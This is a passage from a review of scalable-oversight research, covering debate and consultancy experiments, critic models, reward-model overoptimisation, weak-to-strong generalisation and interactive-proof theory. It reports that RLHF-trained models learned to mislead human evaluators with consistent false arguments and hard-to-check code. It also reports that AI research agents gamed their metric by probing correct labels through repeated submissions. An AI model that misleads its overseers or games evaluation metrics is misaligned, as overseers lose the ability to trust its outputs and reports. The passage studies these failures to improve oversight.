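Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, chosen so that the model's answer was right on exactly three. They scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

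Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the correct answer by itself. In 40, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it said. A model that lied consistently would give people fewer such chances. Half the participants had read an argument for each answer before the conversation. Reading the arguments did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, but it did make them more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

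The second experiment gave people much more time, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Ten people who did their research with no AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 assisted participants. After their research, the assisted participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they counted any support for one of its claims as support for its conclusion.

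### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Debate should make deference harder, because the judge hears two sides and cannot agree with both, but the first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw short quotations that human writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and a written argument for each answer. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

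Debate may help judges only if each side can reply to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written counter-arguments, selected 16 good judges and gave them five minutes per question. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. Chance could easily explain the difference.

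In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judge, so she depended on what the debaters showed her. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges were more accurate in debates and needed less text to decide. Debate was more accurate, and consultancy less accurate, with human experts than with less skilled AI ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and found that more persuasive ones led judges to the truth more often. Recchia and colleagues report that a stronger model had the opposite effect in consultancy, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

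*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, with weaker language models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Missing information and weaker reasoning

Suppose a supplier refuses to show the reviewer its 50,000 lines of code, so she sees only what two debaters choose to quote. One of them quotes a line that leaves a dismissed employee's account open. The reviewer understands the line immediately because she lacked only access to the code.

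Now suppose the judge can see the whole program. The flaw is that two processes can both pass a permission check before either records a change. A debater can point to both places in the code, but the judge still has to work out whether events can happen in that order, and the other debater will offer a plausible reason why they can't. She already has all the code, so showing her more of it won't help.

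Researchers can tell the two situations apart by giving the judge everything the debaters have and seeing whether she still needs them. In the hidden-story experiments, she mostly wouldn't, because QuALITY's questions are meant to be answerable by any fluent, college-educated reader who has read the story carefully. Debate's best early results therefore come from judges who could have answered without it if they had been given half an hour to read. The experiments by Parrish and colleagues fit this explanation, since quotations, which mostly supply information, helped the judges, while arguments, which mostly supply reasoning, did not.

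Results from experiments that hid the story from the judge are useful here because overseers of advanced AI will often lack information too. An agent that has worked for a week, for example, has processed far more than its supervisor can read.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the solution and the argument, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic, played by the same stronger model, also said whether it agreed and why.

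The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they recognise correct solutions and how well they recognise wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. They also looked at how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Share each solves alone | Effect of adding the critic | Judge checks for itself, without and with critic |
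|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67%, 53% |

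The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the judges became 7 to 10 points less likely to approve a wrong solution and no more likely to reject a correct one. The size of the effect depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the large Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection for itself. In the two pairings that failed, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors. The judges also did less checking after seeing a critique and tended to summarise it instead. Because neither condition was met in those two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairings, a different explanation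 could also fit the results.

All the stronger models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict where the critic would help. Even if checking is easier than producing, a critic has nothing to add when the judge already checks as well as the critic does. Rebuttals made almost no difference. Verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after the critic's opening statement in 94 to 99% of cases, so one independent critique gives nearly the same results with less compute.

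In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic ended up within three points of the critic's own accuracy. They seem to have learned to rely on a better checker. That is useful if the checker gives its honest answer, as the critic was free to do here because nobody assigned it a false position to defend. The experiment shows that a weaker judge can benefit from an honest expert, but it doesn't test whether she could resist a dishonest one, when agreeing this closely would be a weakness.

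### People who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers chose participants so that about half held the mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy.

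Among people who judged the statement under debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = .028), which matches 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The statistical test includes only people who changed their answer. If switches towards the truth and away from it were equally likely, an imbalance this large would appear about 2.8% of the time, after a correction for running several tests. The shift is therefore probably more than luck, though this doesn't mean there is a 97.2% chance that debate works.

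The low starting point makes the result harder to interpret. On these numbers, 54 people began with the wrong answer and 38 with the right one. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing again, about 27 of the 54 would have switched to the right answer and 19 of the 38 to the wrong one, bringing the group to 50% without anyone learning anything. That leaves seven or eight points to explain, and 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time.

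Another group in the same study provides better support. Its members' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate and before they discussed it with others. The rise misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .118 after correction). But this group started near 50%, so random guessing couldn't have raised its score, and 63% is well above what guessing would produce in a group of about 127. Together, the two groups' results make a modest benefit likely.

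With consultancy, people's scores went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Finding that only one of the two changes was statistically significant does not test whether debate beats consultancy. The final scores are about nine points apart, and with 92 people in one group and about 80 in the other, chance would produce a gap that size roughly one time in four. The two groups also started ten points apart.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related topics. Some participants read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They scored 58.43%, compared with 50.56% before the debate, with a p-value of 1.0. The correction for multiple tests raises p-values, up to a maximum of 1. The data therefore give no good reason to think that any benefit carried over, though they don't prove that none did.

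The paper's other argument for transfer is that the people tested on a related statement ended up about as accurate as those tested on the debated one. This is weak evidence that the two groups were equally accurate, because both were small and the data are compatible with the related-statement group being anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better. A 13-point drop would cancel most of the original gain.

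The AI judges raised a different problem because most of them could already answer the questions correctly. The table shows accuracy for six models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
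| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Debate improved the human judges more than the models, but five of these six models were still far more accurate than the humans afterward, so the paper's title is easy to misread. A judge that starts at 92% accuracy has little room to improve. The worrying result is that debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to about the level of guessing.

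Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so a model that didn't change its mind may just have been following the first instruction.

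Adding more judges gave mixed results. In human groups that voted after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion didn't improve accuracy further among people who talked the debate over, who scored 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a judge who disagreed with the majority gave up its view 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong.

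### How much rhetoric can do

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked at how easily a debater can win by presentation alone. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. Then they rewrote one side's speeches to repeat an early claim, add length, use jargon or include logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

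On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Some of the rewritten speeches accused the real culprit and others an innocent suspect, so this figure measures the shift towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, though none was individually statistically significant. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people, or people may look harder for tricks on the side they already doubt.

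The estimate applies to tricks that had passed a screening. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none away. On the other hand, nobody trained the debaters to exploit these judges, and a model that practised against them might find much more effective tricks.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and only 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two stories and always second in two others, so the gap may be due to the culprits in the second pair being harder to identify, rather than to speaking order.

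### Which conditions predict a benefit

The clearest predictor of success is a helper who can show the judge decisive evidence that she lacks but can recognise. The hidden-story debates meet this condition, and so does a critic who gives a programmer an input that makes her code fail. It also helps if the judge doesn't already know the answer, if the helper is better than she is at finding errors, and if she does her own checking after hearing the objection. Developers can test the last two conditions in advance, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, but only on tasks where somebody knows the right answers.

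A bigger gap between judge and debater doesn't by itself predict a benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved far fewer puzzles than the model it judged and gained 14 points from a critic, whereas Gemma-3-4B lost about 25 points from watching a debate. Very weak judges may do better when the two sides work together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed answer than to choose between two clever arguments. But if both models make the same mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

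A judge's confidence is some guide to whether the judge is right. Of the people who judged debates for Carro and colleagues, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review, if it is acceptable for about a quarter of the confident ones to be wrong.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

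Whether debate beats consultancy depends on who chooses the consultant's answer. In standard consultancy, the researchers choose it and make it wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it believes. If it is right 75% of the time, as in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the same judge scores 75%. If judges score 70% with debate, then debate would beat standard consultancy by 20 points but lose to open consultancy by five.

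*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The rise is evidence that debate helped, regardless of the consultancy result. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from exposing judges to a consultant arguing for an assigned answer.

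Standard consultancy is a reasonable model of an AI system that tries to mislead its overseer half the time, so researchers who worry about deception have good reason to use it. But without debate, a company would ask the AI system for its answer and its reasons, which standard consultancy models poorly. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for deciding whether to use debate, and it is harder to beat. Elasky and colleagues used it, so their gains are more convincing than equally large gains over standard consultancy would be.

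Another option is double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for the two answers without responding to each other. This controls for the possibility that judges benefit just from hearing both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used it alongside debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The human experiments of October 2026 don't settle whether one can, because Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant an answer instead of letting it choose, and Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition. A future test should also report how many of the model's wrong answers the judges catch, because a judge who always defers to a model that is right 75% of the time will score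 75% without catching any errors.

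## Does oversight hold up when a model is trained against its overseer?

A judge who does well on ordinary answers may do badly on answers from a model trained to win her approval. Training makes the answers she accepts more common, including the wrong ones. Most of the experiments described so far couldn't detect this, because their models hadn't been trained against the judge.

### How training changes what the judge sees

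Take a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 100 answers are right, she accepts 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 90% of what she accepts is right. Now give her questions so hard that the model gets only 5 in 100 right. On average she accepts 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so only about 32% of what she accepts is right. In general, if a share q of the answers are right,

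$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.9q}{0.9q + 0.1(1-q)}$$

Her skill is the same in both cases, and so far nobody has trained anything on her verdicts.

Suppose one of the 100 answers to the hard questions is wrong but polished, such as a program that passes every test she is likely to run. She accepts 95% of such answers and about 9% of other wrong ones, so she still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often she accepts it.

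| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong but polished | Other wrong answers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 7% | 61% | 41% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | under 1% | 91% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | almost none | 93% |
| 60 | 16% | 84% | almost none | 94% |

Training works very well for four rounds. After that, the polished wrong answers slowly replace the right ones, because she accepts them slightly more often. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving. By round 60 she accepts 95% of the wrong answers she sees, up from 10% at the start. A test before training would hardly have revealed the problem, since a sample of 200 answers would include only about two polished wrong ones.

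In real training, a model can discover kinds of wrong answers that it never gave before, which would make things worse. Developers can also stop training early, which would help if they knew when to do so.

Elasky and colleagues worry more about a judge accepting wrong answers than rejecting right ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That is mostly true, but wrongful rejections also matter in the example. If the judge accepted every right answer, the polished wrong ones could never overtake them. The long-run outcome depends on whether she accepts any kind of wrong answer more often than she accepts right ones, which can't be determined from her average error rate.

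### Reward models that score well while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in real language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of the small models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell.

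They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called KL divergence. The true score's gain R then followed two simple curves:

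$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation cancels them. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to predict the results with 60,000.

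Bigger reward models and more labels gave higher true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original model, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping training earlier. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the reward model.

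Training a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length, an easy feature to exploit, didn't prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

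More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and on K, the KL divergence that the developers allow:

$$\text{best gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. This form closely fitted experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the truth, though for the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. The theory is pessimistic in assuming that comparing two answers reveals nothing about the quality of answers that were not compared. It implies that developers should let drift increase only as fast as log M, so one with ten times as many comparisons should allow only a little more optimisation.

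Aouad and colleagues also mention two partial remedies from earlier work. Developers can combine the scores of several reward models or mark down answers whose scores are uncertain. Gao and colleagues discuss another option, collecting fresh labels for the model's current answers during training. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into k such stages adds βd log k to the final true score.

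These remedies help the reward model copy the overseer more accurately, but they don't correct the overseer's own mistakes. If people consistently like a kind of wrong answer, several reward models trained on their labels will probably all score it highly, and new labels will repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiment, in which the stand-in for human judges was correct by definition.

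### When people are the overseers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model against an imitation of human judgement also makes it better at fooling real people. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question, with the passage available, and ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

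For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

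| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than random guessing.

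Before training, the model that answered questions sometimes argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and wrong programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. The original program was still easier to reject because its structure made the error easy to find.

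The researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result either, because they spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs.

This is good evidence that training can make people worse overseers, but weaker evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere. The evaluators had little time and no AI help. Only ten people judged programs, and the evidence that their individual error rates rose was borderline (p = 0.049). The researchers also changed their set of questions partway through and reweighted the results. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and a model that can rarely solve a task gains little by trying to be right, like the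 model in the example that got 5 answers in 100 right. A more capable model might find it easier to earn approval through honest work, at least until its tasks become too hard for it.

When Wen and colleagues tried to catch their trained model's flawed code with a detector that reads internal activations, it did little better than guessing. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

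### Weak opponents and improving ones

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and now works on alignment at the research organisation Resolution, compares the problem to Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He says a Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns to beat that opponent, but picks up bad habits and loses badly to a strong player. Irving used to play at about 1-dan amateur level, and he says playing too many weak opponents makes him worse too.

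The comparison slightly understates the overseer's problem. The rules of Go determine who has won even when one player is weak, so the program gets an accurate record of its wins. When a judge decides who wins, the model also gets credit for a win whenever she mistakenly rules in its favor.

Go programs can avoid bad habits by playing against copies of themselves, because the opponent improves as they do. Debate also gives a language model an improving opponent, though the judge may stay the same. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this with Llama3-8B, a small language model. Two copies debated questions about a story that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. Each debater was rewarded based on the judge's confidence in its side, regardless of which answer was correct.

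Before this stage of training, the model won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages. Afterwards it won 67%, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants received the same kind of training. The judge agreed with them 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but became no more accurate.

After training, debaters also quoted 96% more of the story than before, while consultants quoted about 70% less, though the consultants' figure is noisy. Nearly all the quotations in the consultants' second speeches repeated ones from their first. When GPT-4o judged the same speeches, the debaters who had done best with the original judge also did best (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. So the consultants had probably learned, in part, what worked on the original judge in particular.

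This result is direct evidence that training debaters on a judge's verdicts can make the judge more accurate, but the set-up was favourable. The judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story. Training was also fairly short, and accuracy rose for the first few rounds in the example at the start of this section too. Replies between the debaters seem to have mattered little. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, which has no replies.

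### Training with critics

A critic can help the judge catch errors. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier experiments, including those of McAleese and colleagues, found that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, although critics also report problems that don't exist. This help makes the reviewer more accurate before training starts. But if the coding model then trains on her verdicts, it can learn to write bugs that both she and the critic miss.

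A critic trained on people's rankings of critiques, as McAleese and colleagues' was, could also learn to write objections that only sound right. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that Saunders and colleagues had tested their critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most other work on AI assistance had not.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the overseer an easier task. A weak model reads a stronger model's answer and suggests revisions, without having to solve the problem or give a verdict. With one critique and one revision, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 completed 72.1% of a set of instruction-following tasks, compared with 61.6% without them. On hard science questions, its score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

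Some of this gain probably comes from having a second try. When Phi-4 had 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, at least one succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks without critiques and on 90.8% with them. But the figure was still 88.0% when the researchers chose critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, wherever they could find any. They did not test revision without a critique. On the science questions, the content of the critiques clearly mattered more, since badly chosen ones eliminated the whole gain.

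The researchers then trained strong models to answer without a critique more like they would after reading one. On instruction following, Phi-4's score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller model's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in its best round but fell to 39.3% by the last round.

These gains are weak evidence about what happens when a model is trained on an overseer's mistakes, because Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. This excluded most misleading critiques from the training data. An overseer without an answer key would have to judge which critiques had helped, and training would again favour the errors she accepts.

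### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The experiments described so far try to give the model better verdicts to learn from. In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers accept that some labels are wrong and hope that the strong model won't learn the mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained a large model, the student, on labels from a much smaller one, the supervisor. They compared the student with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 90% and the ceiling 95%, the PGR is 20/25, or 80%, but the student still makes twice as many mistakes as the ceiling model. The PGR also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 93% and the ceiling is 95%, one extra percentage point for the student raises the PGR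 by 50 points.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by training on the weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions |
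| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels |

The third task is the most relevant to oversight, because reward models predict people's preferences. It also had the worst results. The confidence method had the largest effect. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it increased the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method lets the student depart from a label when it assigns high confidence to a different answer. This helps if the student can already produce the correct answer, but it could also increase the student's confidence in its mistakes.

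Training for too long also hurt performance. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake, and the PGR would be zero. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. But larger students, surprisingly, copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

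Later work has mostly confirmed the danger of overfitting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and concludes that the supervisor must already be fairly good and that developers should avoid excessive training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a higher PGR from a two-stage method that improves both the labels and the questions.

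### AI agents that optimise the measure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise.

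The agents also gamed the measure in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so an agent could find an example's correct label by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score rose. On coding tasks, agents got the labels by writing tests and running the programs, without using the weak or the strong model. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Limiting the number of submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very strict.

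Even without the cheating, the agents could learn from each submission's score how close they were to the truth, because the PGR compares predictions with correct labels. Real overseers, and agents working on a task that no person can judge, would have no such score. The tests on new tasks and on the larger model are therefore better evidence than the 97%, and their results were mixed.

### Whose mistakes does the student learn?

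A small model's mistakes may not resemble those of people judging superhuman work, and this could make weak-to-strong results look better than they should. Suppose two supervisors each label 80% of programs correctly, and the student's ceiling is 95%. The first makes mistakes at random, so the student cannot learn them and could get close to 95%, for a PGR near 100%. The second approves every program that has tidy comments, whether or not the program works, and the student can learn that habit. A student that predicted her labels perfectly would score 80%, for a PGR of zero.

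Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their preliminary experiments support it, since mistakes that were harder to imitate led to better generalisation. Smaller models' mistakes seem to be hard for larger models to imitate. Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and likely represent human behaviour well. The programming evaluators in the 2024 experiment are a worrying example, because whether a program passed the two simplest tests correlated with an evaluator's verdict almost as strongly (0.59) as another evaluator's verdict did (0.63).

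The strong models in these tests had also been trained on text that contained people's answers to similar tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out something the models had already seen. Superhuman models may lack this advantage, since knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of supervisor, such as schoolchildren, which would at least replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. But adults judging superhuman research may still make different mistakes from children marking work that adults understand.

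## Can any oversight method be proved to work?

Researchers have proved that several oversight methods work, but only under assumptions that leave out the hardest cases. No proof covers a model that relies on superhuman intuitions and can't break them down into steps people can check. Proofs are still attractive because experiments can only use existing models, while a theorem about debate can apply to debaters of any ability, including ones nobody has built, as long as they meet its assumptions.

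The mathematics comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A useful protocol lets an honest prover succeed with true claims (completeness) and gives any dishonest prover little chance of succeeding with false ones (soundness). The verifier must also do far less work than solving the problem would take. In oversight, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is the judge.

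### From a huge argument to one checkable step

Irving and colleagues began this line of work in 2018 by modeling the human judge as a fast computer program. "Fast" here means that the program runs in polynomial time, so doubling the question's length multiplies the running time by at most some fixed factor, such as eight. The range of questions this judge can settle depends on how many turns the debaters, Alice and Bob, take.

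| Who speaks | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions the program can answer alone | P |
| Alice, once | Questions where a right answer is quick to check | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Whether some proposal survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows with the question's length | Everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

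Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, for example. In symbols, Alice can win a debate about question q before judge H if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means she can open with a statement x₁ and, whatever Bob replies, follow it with a statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts.

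Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can stay short. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob picks that half. Alice then has to divide it in the same way. After about 20 halvings, they are left with a single number that Alice calls prime and Bob doesn't, and the judge tests it. The judge has done some subtraction and one primality test instead of a million. For numbers of up to 300 digits, about 1,000 halvings would be enough.

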